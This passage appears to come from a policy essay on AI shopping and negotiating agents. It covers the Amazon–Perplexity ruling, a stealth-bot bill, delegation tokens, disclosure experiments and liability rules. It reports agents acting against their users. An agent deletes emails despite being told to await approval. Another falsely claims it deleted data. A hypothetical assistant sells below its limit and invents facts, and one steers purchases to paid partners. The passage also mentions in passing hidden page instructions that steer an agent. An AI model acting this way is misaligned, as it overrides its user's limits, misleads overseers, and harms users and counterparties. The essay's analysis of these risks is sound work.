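3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
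5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without contacting Amazon's servers. Amazon argued that these instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address.

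On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. It held that to "access" a computer under the CFAA means to enter it, and that only a person can do so. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". The user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, but Perplexity did not, because it never communicated with them. Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason.

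The court distinguished its 2016 decision holding the company Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. In that case, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

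This is a sensible way to read a law against hacking, but the distinction has little to do with Amazon's complaint. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, Amazon would receive much the same clicks, with the same customer's permission. But Perplexity might then be liable, because its servers would be contacting Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such direct connections, but following that advice would not make an agent identify itself more honestly.

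Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. According to MLex (2026), it also argued that site owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

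The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. The ruling rested on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could change the result.

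### Contract terms and the agent's mistakes

The Ninth Circuit wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Amazon had authorized the access, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing the site. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Such terms can be effective. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which copied data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

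Amazon began to rely on its terms within weeks of losing the appeal. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a pop-up notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon did not use robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want, because a site has to list them by name and Muse had not given one.

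But the terms are a contract with the customer. If Ana sends an agent into a shop that forbids agents, she breaks the contract, and the shop could close her account. To recover from the developer, the shop would need another claim, such as tortious interference, which means wrongfully causing someone to break a contract. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision. In a comment on that post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the decision means for Perplexity's users if they are the ones who legally enter the site. He worries that people could face serious liability simply for not checking the terms of every site they visit.

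The ruling also doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. If Ana's assistant orders ten helmets, the description of the Assistant as a tool makes it easier to argue that the order is hers, as UETA probably provides anyway. But entering a website is different from agreeing to a purchase, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported a rehearing, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when companies are responsible for their agents.

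### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

A bill in Congress would require agents to identify themselves to websites. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced H.R. 9915, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee two months later.

The bill defines a bot broadly, as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and expressly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that does so without first disclosing its identity and purpose. According to Lee's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), the bill would forbid two things:

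- sending a stealth bot to a site in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation;
- intentionally passing a bot off as a human visitor when its work is connected with generative AI.

The ban on posing as a human applies even if the site is not harmed. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of their residents.

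Comet's Assistant would have been at risk under both. Amazon, which already complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, could argue that an agent burdens its commercial operation by skipping the advertisements and recommendations shown to human shoppers. On that reading, the ban would cover nearly any unidentified shopping agent, even one that puts no strain on the servers. The bill also applies to anyone who "directs" a stealth bot, which could include Ana. It would not help Ben, because it requires disclosure only to website operators.

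Much of the bill's support comes from publishers. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) lists The New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and Reddit among its backers, along with the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group that also filed a brief supporting Amazon. Publishers receive huge numbers of automated requests, often disguised as ordinary browsing. Unless they can tell a search engine from a company collecting text to train a model, they can't easily decide which to admit.

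Some people have good reasons to send a bot that doesn't announce itself. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, gives the example of a researcher who requests the same page from different places to see whether a shop charges some customers more. If each request named the study and its purpose, the shop could show the researcher its fairest prices. Journalists investigating algorithmic discrimination, security researchers, and lawyers gathering evidence have the same problem. Lee's draft makes no exception for them.

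Ordinary users have a smaller version of this problem. Ana can walk into a shop, look at helmets and leave without telling anyone what she wants. The bill would not require her assistant to give her name, but would require it to disclose the "specific nature and purpose" of its visit. A shop that learns an agent has come to buy a helmet today has less reason to offer a discount. Someone whose agent is looking up a divorce lawyer or a medical condition might mind even more.

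A narrower rule could require agents to disclose that they are software but not why they are visiting the site. That would protect Ana's privacy but not the researcher's study, since a shop could still show every bot the same prices. An exception for research and journalism would protect the study better, though a company that copies articles to train a model might also describe its work as research.

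### Borrowed credentials and delegation tokens

An agent that shops through Ana's logged-in account uses her credentials rather than its own. Perplexity said that Comet users' passwords stayed on their devices and never reached its servers, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the credentials go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

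Secure storage protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Once logged in, the assistant sent to buy a helmet can usually also read Ana's old orders, change her delivery address or buy a television, and the shop will record all of these actions as Ana's.

The alternative is on-behalf-of delegation, in which the agent has an identity of its own and carries proof of what the user has allowed. It usually builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to an online account without giving it their password. Ana's purchase could work like this:

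1. The assistant's developer registers the assistant with the shop and receives an identifier for it, linked to a secret cryptographic key.
2. When Ana asks for a helmet, the assistant sends her to the shop's own login page. She logs in there, so the assistant never handles her password.
3. The page lists what the assistant wants to do. Ana can approve the list, shorten it or refuse.
4. The shop's login service issues a delegation token, a signed digital credential that names both Ana and the assistant and sets limits on what it may do.
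5. The assistant presents the token with each request and uses its key to prove that it is the agent named there.
6. The shop checks each request against the token and records that the assistant acted for Ana. She can cancel the token at any time without changing her password.

The token itself is a short block of data. In plain words, Ana's might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
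|---|---|---|
| User | Ana, customer 4471 | Shows whose account the agent may use |
| Agent | Shopping assistant 02, with its developer's name | Separates the agent's actions from Ana's |
| Shop | The shop that Ana approved | Prevents use of the token elsewhere |
| Scope | Search for products; buy one bicycle helmet | Rules out the television and the change of address |
| Spending limit | $80, including delivery | Caps the price |
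| Expiry | 6 p.m. on 12 December 2026 | Makes a stolen or forgotten token useless after that time |
| Signature | The login service's digital signature | Reveals any forgery or alteration |

Tobin South, who also wrote the OpenID Foundation's paper on agents and identity, developed a fuller version with several colleagues in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design uses three credentials. One identifies the user through an existing login provider. Another identifies the agent and can describe its developer, abilities and known limitations. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and states what the user has allowed the agent to do. A shop could use these credentials to trace an unfamiliar agent back to a person.

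They also address the problem that people like Ana give orders in ordinary language, while computers enforce precise rules. They translate a request into a list of permissions that the user can inspect and software can enforce. "Buy me a decent helmet" might become permission for one purchase, in one category, below a certain price. The list would not capture the word "decent", so the agent would still have to interpret it.

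### What the shop can check

The token lets a shop check that its login service issued the permission, that nobody has altered it, that it hasn't expired, and that Ana hasn't cancelled it. The shop can also check that the agent holds the right key. If the assistant tries to pay $95, the shop's software can reject the order automatically. This is much better than a written instruction, which the assistant may ignore, as it did with the $9,000 minimum for the car.

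The shop can't check whether Ana meant to buy this particular helmet. Every check succeeds even if the assistant chooses a child's size at $60, or if hidden instructions on a malicious product page steer it to a useless helmet at $79. The token proves that Ana permitted a kind of purchase, but the assistant decides how to use that permission. The shop also can't tell whether Ana read the permissions before clicking "approve."

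One remedy is for the shop to send Ana the exact basket and wait for her approval before charging her card. That gives much better evidence of what she wanted, but the assistant is less useful to her if she has to approve every purchase. Asking for approval makes most sense when the goods are expensive or she can't return them.

If a token with an $80 spending limit worked at several shops, an assistant could spend $80 at each unless the shops shared a running total. The shop could also see from the limit how much Ana is willing to pay. That may not matter for a helmet with a fixed price, but it would matter a lot in a negotiation. If Ben could read in a token that Ana's assistant may sell for as little as $9,000, he would have no reason to offer more. For bargaining, it would be better for a bank or another intermediary to hold the limit and only approve or refuse the final price.

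A limit that the other side can see has a legal advantage, because a shop that has read an assistant's spending limit could hardly claim that the assistant had apparent authority to spend more.

### European identity wallets

A token is only as reliable as the evidence of who approved it. If a thief has Ana's password, he can log in as her and approve an agent of his own. The European Union's digital identity wallets could make that harder. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state must offer its residents such a wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet, typically a phone app, holds officially verified identity data and electronic attestations, which are signed statements of facts such as the holder's age or professional qualifications.

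Ana could use her wallet when she approves the assistant's permissions, so that the token would be backed by a verified identity instead of just a password. The regulation also requires the largest online platforms to let users log in with the wallet if they ask.

The attestations can cover the power to represent a person or a company. A dealership's employee could prove that she may buy cars for the firm, then delegate part of that power to an agent. The seller would have evidence that the firm authorized the employee and that she authorized the agent. A token without that evidence might show only that someone at the dealership had started the agent.

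The wallet doesn't make the assistant a legal representative, and it is designed for a human to decide when to share something from it. If Ana let the assistant use the wallet freely, she would be lending out a credential far more powerful than a shop password. She would be safer using the wallet once to approve a narrow token and giving the assistant only that token.

Wallets could also answer part of the objection to the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, because they let people prove one fact without revealing others. In principle, an agent could prove that a verified adult had sent it without revealing who. A website could then block swarms of anonymous bots and still admit Ana's assistant. This would not solve the researcher's problem, because the shop would still know that the visitor was a bot.

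### Is there a right to delegate?

All these credentials depend on the website's cooperation. A shop that doesn't want agents can refuse to issue tokens, and Ana's assistant would then have to go back to using her login or stay off the site. Perplexity's refusal to identify Comet makes some sense, since Amazon wanted the identification so that it could block the agent.

Perplexity bases its case on the user's freedom. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it wrote that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". On this view, Ana may buy the helmet herself, so the shop should have no say in whether she or an assistant clicks the buttons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in the appeal. The Ninth Circuit was sympathetic, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Delegation can matter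 even more to someone whose disability makes a shop's website hard to use.

However, the comparison with hired labour is not enough to support Perplexity's argument, because being free to hire someone does not oblige others to deal with that person. A physical shop, for example, can generally turn away a personal shopper even if the shopper's client is welcome.

Amazon prefers to compare agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Comet rather poorly, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's dishes to the public and may bring it new customers, whereas Comet's user already has an Amazon account and is placing her own order. Amazon would answer that Meta and Perplexity are large businesses sending software into its store on behalf of many people at once. Both descriptions are accurate, and courts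 will have to decide which one matters. The Ninth Circuit sided with the user for the purposes of one statute.

Site owners have several reasons to set terms for agents, some better than others. An agent with full use of an account can leak data or place orders that the shop later has to refund. A small website may not be able to handle thousands of agents comparing prices every minute. Delegation tokens address much of the security concern because they limit what an agent can do and let the shop block one that misbehaves. They don't reduce traffic by themselves, but a shop can slow down an agent it can identify.

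Shops would still have a commercial objection to agents. Perplexity accuses Amazon of caring more about showing advertisements and influencing what people buy than about making shopping easier. If a shop offered agents no tokens, or turned away one that identified itself and stayed within its limits, lost advertising income would be a likely explanation. A shop may fairly want to protect that income, and it could charge agents a fee to replace it. But lost advertising is a much weaker reason than security for refusing Ana's agent, especially if the shop is so large that she can't easily buy elsewhere.

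## Experiments on detecting an AI stand-in and on disclosing one

A shop's software can check a delegation token, but Ben has only the emails. Experiments suggest that he probably couldn't tell from the prose that Ana hadn't written them, so he could learn something from a label. However, the one experiment on imitating a particular person is too small to prove much.

### Can people tell?

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, a variant of the Turing test that asks whether a machine can pass for a specific individual. An interrogator chats by text with a target, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator pretending to be that target, both of whom use aliases. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator can't just ask about an old birthday present. After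 at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to pick out the real target.

The researchers first ran the game with 30 people, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators correctly told a friend from someone imitating that friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not measurably better than the roughly 15 expected from guessing. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average.

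The team then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using an archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. For each reply, the system found the archived passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, along with his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a short autobiography. It also imitated human typing speed. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing that an AI was involved.

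In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while a friend impersonated him, and the interrogator chose the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author thirteen times.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. A fair coin tossed ten times splits seven to three or more unevenly about 34% of the time, and one tossed twenty times splits thirteen to seven or more unevenly about 26% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the researchers would have needed at least nine out of ten or fifteen out of twenty.

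The 95% confidence interval for thirteen out of twenty runs from 43% to 82%, so the friends could have been guessing, or they could be able to recognise the author four times in five. If the true rate were 65%, it would take roughly 85 rounds to be likely to show that they did better than chance. It is also too early to say that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it can pass for him.

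The design raises further doubts. The author had to answer two chats at once in the head-to-head rounds, and his friends had already read the system's messages in an earlier round. The system imitated only one person, and its model is now several generations old.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. Some participants had noticed too many emojis, or the same "Yo bruh" three times. One thought the real author would have pushed back when insulted.

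Ben can't use clues like these, because he has never met Ana and doesn't know how she writes. He could at most notice that the emails don't sound human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, for the human in 73% of games. Unlike Ben, who is shopping for a car, those judges were trying to spot a machine.

People are even less able to detect an AI from its decisions alone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, paid 647 people to pick out the choices that ChatGPT had made in simple economic games. The participants could do so only when they also saw the written reasons for the choices, so they would not be able to recognise an agent that only clicks "accept".

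### Sounding like Ana and deciding like her

An assistant could copy Ana's style perfectly and still make choices that she wouldn't. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers then asked both the humans and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

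The twins' answers correlated with the humans' at about 0.20 on average, where 1 would mean the twins perfectly predicted how people differ from one another and 0 would mean they didn't predict it at all. The researchers compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

They also measured how closely each twin's answers matched its human's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only demographic facts such as age, income and political party. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers therefore improved its predictions only slightly over a short demographic profile. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results.

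The twins' answers were closer to those of the model without personal data than to those of the people they represented. They also erred in consistent directions. For example, their answers showed more knowledge than those of their human counterparts and more trust in other people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so the people an agent represents worst may also be the least able to recover from its mistakes.

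If Ana tells her assistant only to "get a decent price", the terms it accepts may depend more on the model's general idea of a seller than on what it has learned from her inbox. Ben would be wrong to treat an email in her style as good evidence that she would have agreed to its terms. The study also weakens any claim that an agent speaks for her because it knows her well. But the twins had to guess, because they had no instructions and couldn't ask their humans anything. An assistant can follow a stated limit or check with its user, so the study gives no reason to doubt a message that Ana has approved.

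### What happens when people know

In the classic disclosure experiment, published in 2019, Luo and colleagues reported that telling customers at the start of a sales call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. Those bots followed highly structured scripts and predate today's language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

More recent experiments come closer to Ana's situation, because the AI acts for a real person who gains or loses money. Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. The other player made two choices, one that applied if the partner decided personally and one that applied if ChatGPT did.

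| Game | Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Trusts the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | Cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if both do it | Cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, where both try to pick the same option | Picks the most common option | 69% | 60% |

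In the fifth game, players who proposed how to split a sum of money offered about 6% less when ChatGPT, rather than their partner, would decide whether to accept. Whether the AI followed the partner's preferences, given in answers to seven either-or questions, made no difference to players' overall earnings. The gaps between the human and AI cases may be somewhat exaggerated, because asking people to choose for both invites them to treat the two differently.

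Other participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved much as people did towards a human, even though they expected others to delegate and their partners delegated 41% of decisions. Partners who knew that the other side would find out whether they had delegated did so slightly less, at 38%. So people became more cautious when they learned that AI was involved in a particular decision, but not when they only knew that it might be.

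*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) separated the effect of an AI label from the effect of AI behaviour by using only human players. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know their own label.

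In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human (£0.725 against £0.879). Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human an average of 3.3 points in their opening proposals and the supposed AI 2.4.

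Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human, which is what Ben would learn from a label saying that an AI assistant was writing for Ana. The gap was £0.148 in those groups and £0.160 where the AI supposedly acted for itself, so naming a human principal did little or nothing to remove the penalty. The experiment can't rule out a modest reduction in the penalty.

Using AI to help write a message seems to matter much less than letting it make the decision. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,637 people. One player wrote a message to persuade another to entrust them with money, sometimes using an AI tool that suggested text. Telling recipients about the tool did not clearly change how much they sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. In the second experiment, messages written without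 AI earned slightly more, whether or not recipients knew how they were written. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment on research blog posts in eleven countries, also found that readers did not distrust AI-written text when they knew its source.

This contrast fits the European Commission's distinction between an email that Ana's assistant sends alone, which needs the EU's label, and one that Ana reviews and sends herself, which doesn't. But the studies used different games and different participants, and no single experiment has yet shown that people accept AI drafting but penalise AI decisions.

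Conversation can also reduce the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against a chatbot. Cooperation rose from 49% to 84% after a single exchange of messages before play, and once people could talk to their partner, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. But the chatbot kept its word, so the experiment can't show how Ben would react to Ana's assistant inventing a previous owner's absence. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation.

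### What an agent reveals about its user

Disclosure may also affect what information people are comfortable receiving. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 Americans messages containing private information, such as one telling a mutual friend about someone's recovery from an abusive relationship. Participants took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Some read that the sender's AI assistant would share the information automatically, and others that the sender would share it personally. Each scenario had nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person.

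Using an AI made people less willing to accept messages that identified someone. Among recipients, acceptance of messages with names or other direct identifiers fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders were sharing their own information, and by 13 to 15 points when the information was about somebody else. But recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages about other people who remained anonymous.

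An agent that writes as Ana nearly always identifies her, because her name is on the email. If it told Ben that she was selling because of her overdue bills, it would be sending the kind of message that recipients in the study liked least from an AI. Ana might mind too, since senders were less willing to let an assistant share messages about them that identified them. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and these differences come from an exploratory analysis. The researchers argue that people should be able to see when AI has taken over a meaningful part of a conversation.

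Even when an AI agent is labelled, people may be unsure who decided what. Leonardo Borges built a personal assistant called Liv and added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) covers two months of use and reports twelve group members' answers to a questionnaire. Liv soon had its own name, picture and telephone number, so the friends knew that it was software and whose it was. But when it posted a message, they couldn't tell whether Borges had just asked for it, had given a standing instruction earlier, or knew nothing about it.

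Liv also revealed more than Borges had authorised. When a friend suggested lunch the following Friday, it replied that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11 p.m. A mother who had agreed to have Liv in the group shared a photo of her baby, but no one had explained that a system under Borges's control would process the image and could store information from it. Borges and Gill therefore distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of what people say.

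Borges built the assistant, studied it, coded the material alone and runs a business selling similar assistants. His friends had chosen to stay in the groups and take part. The study is good evidence that such confusion can happen, but not of how common it is. It also differs from Ana's case because Liv spoke under its own name for most of the period. If friends who knew about the assistant couldn't tell what its owner had approved, a buyer who has never heard of it is unlikely to do better.

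### Does a penalty justify a duty?

Someone opposed to mandatory disclosure could cite the 18% penalty. In the bargaining game, people treated players worse because of a label, although those players were human and the rules were the same for everyone. A duty to disclose would expose Ana to the same treatment, and would be hardest on people who depend on an assistant because they have a disability or struggle to write. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, mistrust can leave both sides worse off, not only the person using the AI.

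The same penalty makes voluntary disclosure unlikely to work. If Ana discloses her assistant and other sellers hide theirs, buyers may offer her less while treating the others as human. A duty that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. In the bargaining game, groups in which every player was labeled as AI earned nearly as much on average as all-human groups, £0.768 against £0.805. The averages were close partly because the players were dividing a fixed number of points, but Ana and Ben are also largely dividing a fixed sum when they haggle over a car.

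The penalty also suggests that the use of AI matters to recipients, which helps a regulator who has to prove that concealing it was material. But that doesn't settle whether recipients are entitled to know. Ben would probably offer less if he knew that Ana needed cash by Friday, and the law doesn't normally make her tell him. A better argument for disclosure is that the assistant changes the risks Ben takes, because it may invent facts about the car or agree to a price that Ana has forbidden. This argument is weak for an email that Ana has read and approved, and strongest when the assistant decides and writes alone, which is also where the experiments find the clearest reaction.

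None of these recent experiments tests the arrangement in Ana's story, in which an agent negotiates a real sale in its user's name with a stranger who has no reason to suspect an AI is involved. A useful trial would randomly assign buyers to receive no notice, a notice that an AI helped with the writing, or a notice that an AI was negotiating alone. It would record prices, completed sales, and how carefully buyers checked the seller's claims. If a label led Ben to offer $300 less but not to ask for the car's papers, it would cost Ana money without protecting him from the lie about the single owner.

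## What duties principals, developers and platforms should carry

A label would have warned Ben about Ana's assistant, but it would not have stopped the assistant from selling her car for $800 less than she allowed. That might have been prevented if Ana had read the email before it went out, if the developer had made the software check the price, or if Ben had called Ana.

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Judge Learned Hand set out this test in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. If several parties could prevent the same loss, the duty should fall on whoever can do so at the lowest cost, allowing for how much of the loss each would prevent.

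### Who could have saved the $800?

Suppose the assistant breaks a seller's price limit in 2% of sales, and each breach costs either the seller or the buyer $800. The expected loss is then $16 per sale. These figures are invented, as are the costs of three possible precautions:

- The developer adds a check, separate from the AI model, that holds any acceptance below the seller's limit until she approves it. This costs $200,000 a year, or $0.40 for each of 500,000 sales, and catches 90% of breaches.
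- Ana reads each acceptance before it goes out. With the interruption this takes her six minutes, worth $3, and catches every breach.
- Ben telephones Ana to confirm the price. This takes him ten minutes, worth $5, and also catches every breach.

| Precaution | Cost per sale | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's price check | $0.40 | $14.40 | $14.00 |
| Ana reads the acceptance | $3.00 | $16.00 | $13.00 |
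| Ben telephones, knowing about the assistant | $5.00 | $16.00 | $11.00 |
| Ben telephones, not knowing about it | $5.00 | $1.60 | –$3.40 |

The last row assumes that one seller in ten uses such an assistant. Without a label, Ben can't tell which sellers do, so he would have to call every seller.

On these numbers, the duty should fall on the developer. The developer's check reduces the expected loss to $1.60, so reading acceptances just to check the price is no longer worth $3 of Ana's time. A label would make Ben's call worthwhile if nobody else took precautions, but the call would still be the most expensive way to prevent the error.

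The answer depends on the numbers. If the assistant handled fewer than about 143,000 sales a year, the check would cost over $1.40 per sale and Ana's reading would be better value. Below about 14,000 sales, the check would not be worth building. This is a reason to expect less of a hobbyist who gives away an agent than of Meta. If the assistant broke limits in 10% of sales, the check would leave an expected loss of $8, and Ana should read the acceptances as well.

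The answer can also depend on the facts of a single sale. If Ana only told the assistant to "get a decent price", the software has no figure to check, and only she knows what price she would regret. If Ben offered $9,200 and got the reply "Great, $8,200 it is", he could prevent the loss by asking a one-line question.

An economist might count only the waste from the dispute that follows a breach, such as a lawyer's letter or a cancelled sale, because Ben gains the $800 that Ana loses. If that waste came to $300 per breach, the developer's check would still have the highest net benefit, at $5, compared with $3 for Ana's reading and $1 for Ben's call.

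### What users should do

Ana's cheapest precaution is to tell the assistant what only she knows. She can type a minimum price in seconds and state how many owners the car has had, which the developer can't easily discover. If the assistant invents a fact about the car in 1% of sales, at a cost of $1,200 each time, the expected loss is $12 per sale, while filling in a short form about the car might take $2 worth of her time. The form helps only if the developer makes the assistant stick to it.

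Rida would make safeguards stricter at each of the four levels of delegation. Drafts need the user's approval, and routine tasks need a spending cap or a list of approved services. An agent that buys or signs should also carry proof of its authority, such as an electronic statement that it may spend up to €100. An agent that runs a chain of transactions needs budgets, approved lists and a kill switch.

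This is a sensible scale, but an assistant can move along it within one email thread. It might arrange a viewing for Saturday and, two messages later, accept an offer for the car. The duty to review should therefore depend on the message. Ana needn't approve "Ten o'clock suits me", but she should normally approve a price unless the software reliably enforces her limit. Review fails when people approve messages without reading them, which is more likely if the assistant asks them to approve every message.

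Users should also correct errors promptly. If Ana sees the false statement about the single owner on Wednesday morning, emailing Ben takes little effort and may stop him from selling his old car. A prompt correction should limit what she owes him for the false statement, but it shouldn't automatically release her from the price, because she could then wait a few hours for a better offer and call the first one a mistake.

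### Disclosure, confirmation and records

The developer is also best placed to make disclosure the default, because it can write the notice once for all its users. A user who adds one voluntarily may get lower offers than users who don't. Few developers seem to have made disclosure the default by the end of 2025. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) found no documented default disclosure for 21 of 30 agents, and providers of business agents generally left disclosure to their customers. That edition is still the latest on the Index's website, so these figures don't show what changed after the EU's rule began to apply in August 2026.

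Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose both that they are AI and whom they represent, as part of being honest. A seller needs to know who the buyer is to judge whether the buyer can pay. A human agent who conceals her principal can become liable on the contract herself, so she has a reason to mention the principal, but software does not. Riedl and Desai think payment systems already solve much of this problem for online purchases, because a bank vouches for the buyer and can often reverse a mistaken payment.

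The gap is in dealings before any payment. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to charge. Ana's haggling with Ben has the same gap, because no bank checks the assistant's promises. Riedl and Desai warn that courts may hold developers liable for harm if the developers hide the agent or the person it works for.

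A common proposal is for agents to check with their principals before making important commitments, and some products already do this. In the index, four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Waiting for approval causes delay, and a buyer may go elsewhere while Ana is asleep.

Telling an agent to ask first is also unreliable. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The developer should therefore put the confirmation step in the software that sends the email, where the model can't skip it.

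Records help to establish afterwards what happened. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave users detailed records of their actions. But an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in its current session. For Ana and Ben, the useful record is a timestamped copy of her instructions and every message the assistant sent or received. That record would contain Ben's private messages, so the developer would have to protect it.

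### Loyalty to the user

An assistant can respect every limit its user sets and still cheat her. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays the higher price because its company has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. The developer of Ana's assistant could do something similar by taking a fee from a chain of car dealers and steering her towards the chain's offers instead of Ben's.

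Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, propose a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to users. These companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
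- use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief argues that disclosing conflicts is not enough by itself, because users often can't see which options the agent passed over. It also questions whether private lawsuits would be enough, since each user typically loses little. It proposes starting with sectors that already have such duties, including health care and finance, so sellers like Ana might not be covered at first.

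The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published as a draft on 29 June, would also cover ordinary online business. Warner introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to the Commerce Committee with Warner as its only listed sponsor, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session's two-year term ends in early January 2027.

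Under the June draft, an agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for her. It may not pass its authority to another company's software without her specific permission. No contract or consent can waive these duties. If the Act covered the sale of Ana's car, accepting $8,200 would clearly breach them.

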